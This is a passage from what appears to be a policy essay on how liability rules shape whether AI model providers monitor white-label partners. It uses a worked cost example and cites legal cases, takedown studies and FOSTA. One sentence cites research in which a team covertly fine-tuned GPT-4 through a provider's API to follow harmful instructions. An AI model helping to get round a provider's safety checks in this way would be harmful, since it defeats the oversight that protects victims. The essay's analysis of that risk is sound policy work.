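The reviews would cost $2 million, and closing 16 accounts would cost the provider $160,000 in lost business. The provider could therefore prevent $16 million of harm for $2.16 million, but whether it does so depends on the liability rule.

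| Rule | Cost to the provider of not reviewing | Cost to the provider of reviewing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2.16 million | Don't review |
| Liability only for actual knowledge | $0 | $2.16 million | Don't review |
| Duty of reasonable diligence | $16 million | $2.16 million | Review |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $6.16 million | Review |

A rule based on actual knowledge gives the provider no more reason to look than having no liability. If it reviews its partners and keeps the 16 harmful ones it finds, it owes $16 million, so it would drop them. Even then, it would be $2.16 million worse off than if it had never looked. Complaints or wilful blindness could still make it liable for a particular partner, but knowing only that about 2 per cent of its partners are harmful rarely would.

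Under a duty of reasonable diligence, the provider pays for the harm a review would have prevented, so reviewing is much cheaper than not reviewing. The victims of the four partners the review misses get nothing from the provider, because it did what the law required.

Strict liability compensates those victims, which costs the provider another $4 million. Reviews and damages then total $6 million, or about $6,100 for each of the 984 remaining partners. The provider loses money on any honest partner that brings in less than that. Under the diligence rule, the threshold is only about $2,000.

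Every partner in the example is worth $10,000, but real partners vary. A small company with a homework app might pay the provider $3,000 a year, while the app is worth far more than that to the students who use it. Under strict liability, the provider would drop the company because it doesn't receive the benefit that goes to students.

Raising prices might not save the small partners either. If 500 honest partners left and the four undetected harmful ones stayed, the $4 million would be split among 484 partners instead of 984. Each partner's share would rise from about $4,100 to $8,300, and more of the honest partners might leave.

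Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly cut off 3 per cent of honest partners, about 29 lose their access and the provider loses another $290,000, bringing the cost of reviewing to $2.45 million. That is still far less than $16 million, but almost two-thirds of the 45 partners the provider cuts off are honest, because honest partners far outnumber dishonest ones.

An appeal could pay for itself. Giving each of the 45 partners a second $2,000 review would cost $90,000, and if that restored 20 honest partners, the provider would recover $200,000 a year in business.

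The example has so far assumed that everyone who is harmed sues the provider, which is unlikely in a white-label market because many victims never learn whose model was involved. Suppose victims recover only a tenth of what the provider owes. Under the diligence rule, not reviewing then costs the provider $1.6 million, while reviewing costs $2.45 million. Not reviewing is also cheaper under strict liability, at $2 million compared with $2.85 million. The provider has a reason to review only if victims recover more than about 15 per cent of what it owes.

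For cases where many victims can't sue, Spier and Van Loo suggest damages above the actual loss, class actions or enforcement by a public agency. In the example, making the provider pay ten times the loss in the few cases that reach court would restore its reason to review. But if most victims happened to sue, the provider would pay far more than the harm it could have prevented.

### When courts punished the company that looked

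Two early internet cases show how liability can discourage a provider from checking what it carries. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, partly because it didn't review the newsletter before publication. In 1995 another court treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened what users posted on its bulletin boards. A lawyer who read both decisions would have advised an online service to stop screening. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to reverse the Prodigy ruling.

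Spier and Van Loo think both courts should have asked what the company could have done to prevent harm, given its technology and money. If a court instead considers what the company has already done, the company can defend itself by having done nothing. Under their test, switching off its logs wouldn't help a model provider that could reasonably have kept them on.

### Apple and the pictures it didn't scan

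Apple developed a tool called NeuralHash to recognise known child abuse images, but decided not to use it and encrypted more of its customers' files. People whose childhood abuse appears in such images sued over iCloud in *Amy v. Apple*, which was dismissed in July 2026. They argued that the lack of any scanning was a design defect, since Apple's competitors use a similar tool called PhotoDNA.

Judge Noël Wise held that Section 230 protected Apple even if it knew in general that people used iCloud to share abuse images. Apple also hadn't broken its duty to report such images, because it had never identified any. Wise was plainly unhappy with the result. She wrote that the law allows companies to scan but doesn't require it, and that Congress would have to change the law if it wanted companies to look.

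The case shows that a company can avoid liability without scanning for abuse images, but it doesn't show that fear of liability made Apple drop scanning. Section 230 would probably have protected Apple if it had scanned and missed some images. The duty to report is more likely to discourage scanning, because it begins only when a company learns of an image. Apple also had a privacy reason not to scan. Eric Goldman defends its choice in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026), arguing that compulsory scanning of private files would give criminals and governments a new way to access them.

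That argument is less persuasive for a hosted model. Apple can store a file without reading it, but requests to a hosted model normally reach the provider in readable form, so filtering them requires no new access to their contents. Goldman's concern applies more strongly to keeping the requests afterwards, since anyone who breaks into the provider's systems could read them.

Goldman expects the Apple case to go to the Ninth Circuit. West Virginia is also challenging the same design choices in court. It alleges that they "recklessly and foreseeably enabled" illegal conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026).

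### Takedown notices and FOSTA

Under American copyright law, a service that hosts users' material can keep its legal protection by removing the material promptly once it receives a valid notice. The service usually loses little by removing one page and risks a lawsuit by leaving it up, so it has little reason to check whether the complaint is right.

In a 2004 test, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text by Multatuli, a nineteenth-century author whose work was long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. It then sent them false copyright complaints, and seven of the ten removed the text. Ten companies are a small sample, but the complaints were easy to recognize as false.

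In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined about 1,800 takedown requests sampled from more than 100 million, most of them automated requests to Google's search engine. In about 4 per cent, the targeted material plainly didn't match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised other doubts. A doubtful request isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures don't measure how much lawful material was removed. But they suggest that a provider shouldn't treat complaints about a partner as proven, especially when cancelling a key shuts down a whole business.

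FOSTA, the 2018 law that removed some of Section 230's protection in trafficking cases, is a harsher example. Days after the Senate passed it, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States instead of trying to review them more carefully. It said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. The closure removed the ads for people seeking ordinary dates as well as for any traffickers.

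FOSTA's other effects are hard to measure because the federal government seized Backpage a few days before the president signed the law. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once, and that the market had moved to other sites, many of them abroad, which made evidence harder to collect. In a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, most of the 98 sex workers who responded online said their finances had become less stable. The respondents weren't a random sample, and the survey couldn't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of losing Backpage.

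Craigslist gave up little or no revenue when it closed its personal ads. A model provider depends on its partners for revenue, so it wouldn't drop them all. But it might well drop a small category, such as companion apps or art tools that allow nudity, if one lawsuit could cost more than the category earns.

### Does liability stop companies from inventing things?

The studies that Spier and Van Loo review are mixed on whether liability slows innovation, as providers often warn it would. In one, manufacturers spent more on research as their liability risk rose from low to moderate, and less once it became high. In another, medical device patents fell after states capped damages for pain and suffering, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer devices.

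The study closest to a white-label market is about medical implants. Lawsuits against implant makers and their wealthy suppliers were associated with fewer new patents among the implant makers, but not among the suppliers. A plausible explanation is that suppliers of plastics and silicone stopped selling to this small, risky market and kept selling to others. A large model provider could similarly withstand strict liability easily while makers of medical or companion apps lost access to its models.

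Spier and Van Loo also cite a study that found rising liability risk led to roughly 20 per cent more small corporations between 1967 and 1980. They use it to answer the worry that liability favours big companies, but the increase could also mean that large companies moved dangerous work into small ones that couldn't pay damages. An AI provider could likewise leave its riskiest products to thinly funded partners, which is a good reason not to let a partner's separate legal identity determine who pays damages.

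### What is known about API monitoring

There is little direct evidence on how liability affects the way AI providers monitor their partners. Without internal documents, it's hard to tell whether a provider that offers zero retention stopped keeping records at the request of its customers or its lawyers.

The simple example leaves out other motives for monitoring. Most large providers do some monitoring even though courts have rarely held them liable, perhaps because they worry about their reputation, regulators, or future court rulings. These motives are probably weaker when the provider's name isn't on the product.

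The example's figures are also uncertain. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from models that downstream developers had modified, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Nobody can therefore be sure whether 2 per cent of partners are harmful or far fewer. If only two in 1,000 were harmful, a full review would cost more than the harm it prevented, and a provider would do better to review only partners in risky categories.

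Catching 16 out of 20 may also be optimistic. Williams and colleagues describe research in which a team covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to follow harmful instructions. Scale is another difficulty, since Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Reviewing 18,000 organisations at $2,000 each would cost $36 million.

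### Protecting a provider that looks

A legislature could provide that running safety checks, such as reviewing the photo app, doesn't by itself make a provider liable, though the provider could still be liable for ignoring what it found. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online intermediaries similarly don't lose their protection from liability just because they investigate illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

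The protection could also cover reporting. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal to shield gatekeepers that report suspicions about their clients to a regulator, as long as they continue to act in good faith. A provider might then report every partner that looked slightly odd and leave the regulator to find the serious cases.

Protecting providers that review their partners also invites token checks. Suppose the provider in the example sent each partner a questionnaire, at a cost of $50 each, and caught one harmful partner. If that earned full protection, the provider would save about $2.1 million compared with a proper review, and the public would suffer another $15 million of harm. To prevent this, the law would have to specify what a good review includes, and that list would soon be out of date.

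### Acting on notice

Requiring a provider to act on credible complaints costs it much less than requiring it to review every partner. Suppose victims report 12 of the 20 harmful partners, and mistaken or malicious complaints name 30 honest ones. Reviewing all 42 costs $84,000, and closing the 12 harmful accounts loses $120,000. If half of the year's harm has happened by then, the provider prevents $6 million in harm for about $200,000.

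But the victims have to suffer before anyone acts, and they have to know where to complain. The woman in the photo-app example sees only the partner's watermark. The Take It Down Act may give her some help. Since May 2026, it has required many American platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. That can get a picture removed from a social network, but the app can go on making more. The law applies to platforms that publish users' content, so it probably doesn't reach a provider that only answers a partner's requests.

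### Finding the partner and the model

Identity checks would make it easier to sue the partner, which is the best outcome if the partner can pay. They would also make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. But they don't show what an app will do or ensure that the company can pay damages. Cliq's clients used shell companies even though banks check merchants' identities. Strict checks would also exclude some honest developers, particularly in countries where company records are poor.

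If checks lead to inspections and penalties, the provider gains considerable power over other businesses. Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that such duties, if badly designed, can create "unaccountable authority". A right to an explanation and an appeal would reduce the danger, though a start-up whose product has stopped working may fail before its appeal is decided.

Disclosing which model is behind a brand would address the problem that made both liability rules fail in the example. If victims recovered 20 per cent of what the provider owed instead of 10 per cent, not reviewing would cost the provider $3.2 million under the diligence rule, and reviewing would again be cheaper.

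A label on the app might be unreliable, because an app can use several models and change them overnight. Partners may also have a fair commercial reason to keep their suppliers secret. A better rule would require the partner to record which model produced each output and to disclose it to anyone with a credible claim. The photo-app company could still ignore a claimant's request, so the provider would need matching records of its own.

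### Insurance and fallback liability

Compulsory insurance would give victims of a penniless partner someone to collect from. It would also give insurers a reason to ask about filters and complaints before setting a price. In the example, however, the average premium for unscreened partners would have to be at least $20,000, twice what each partner is worth to the provider. After a review it would be about $4,100. Insurance therefore depends on screening and can't replace it.

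Insurers also commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. A policy might pay when a legitimate photo-editing app's filter fails, but not when an app advertises that it undresses people. Insurance would then not compensate the woman for harm by the kind of partner she most needs protection from.

Under fallback liability, the partner pays first and the provider pays whatever the victim can't recover. Spier and Van Loo favour this order because it keeps pressure on the wrongdoer while giving the intermediary a reason to prevent harm. The rule would encourage a provider to choose partners with money or insurance. It would also disadvantage honest start-ups, which have neither. If the harmful partners are all penniless, the provider pays as much as it would under strict liability.

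A cap could reduce that bill, but only if it isn't too low. With a cap of $100,000 for each harmful partner, the provider in the example would choose not to review, because that would cost it $2 million, while reviewing would cost $2.85 million, including the wrongful cut-offs. With a cap of $200,000, it would review, because that would cost $3.25 million instead of $4 million. Honest partners worth as little as $3,000 a year could then keep their access, but the victims of each harmful partner it missed would still be $800,000 short.
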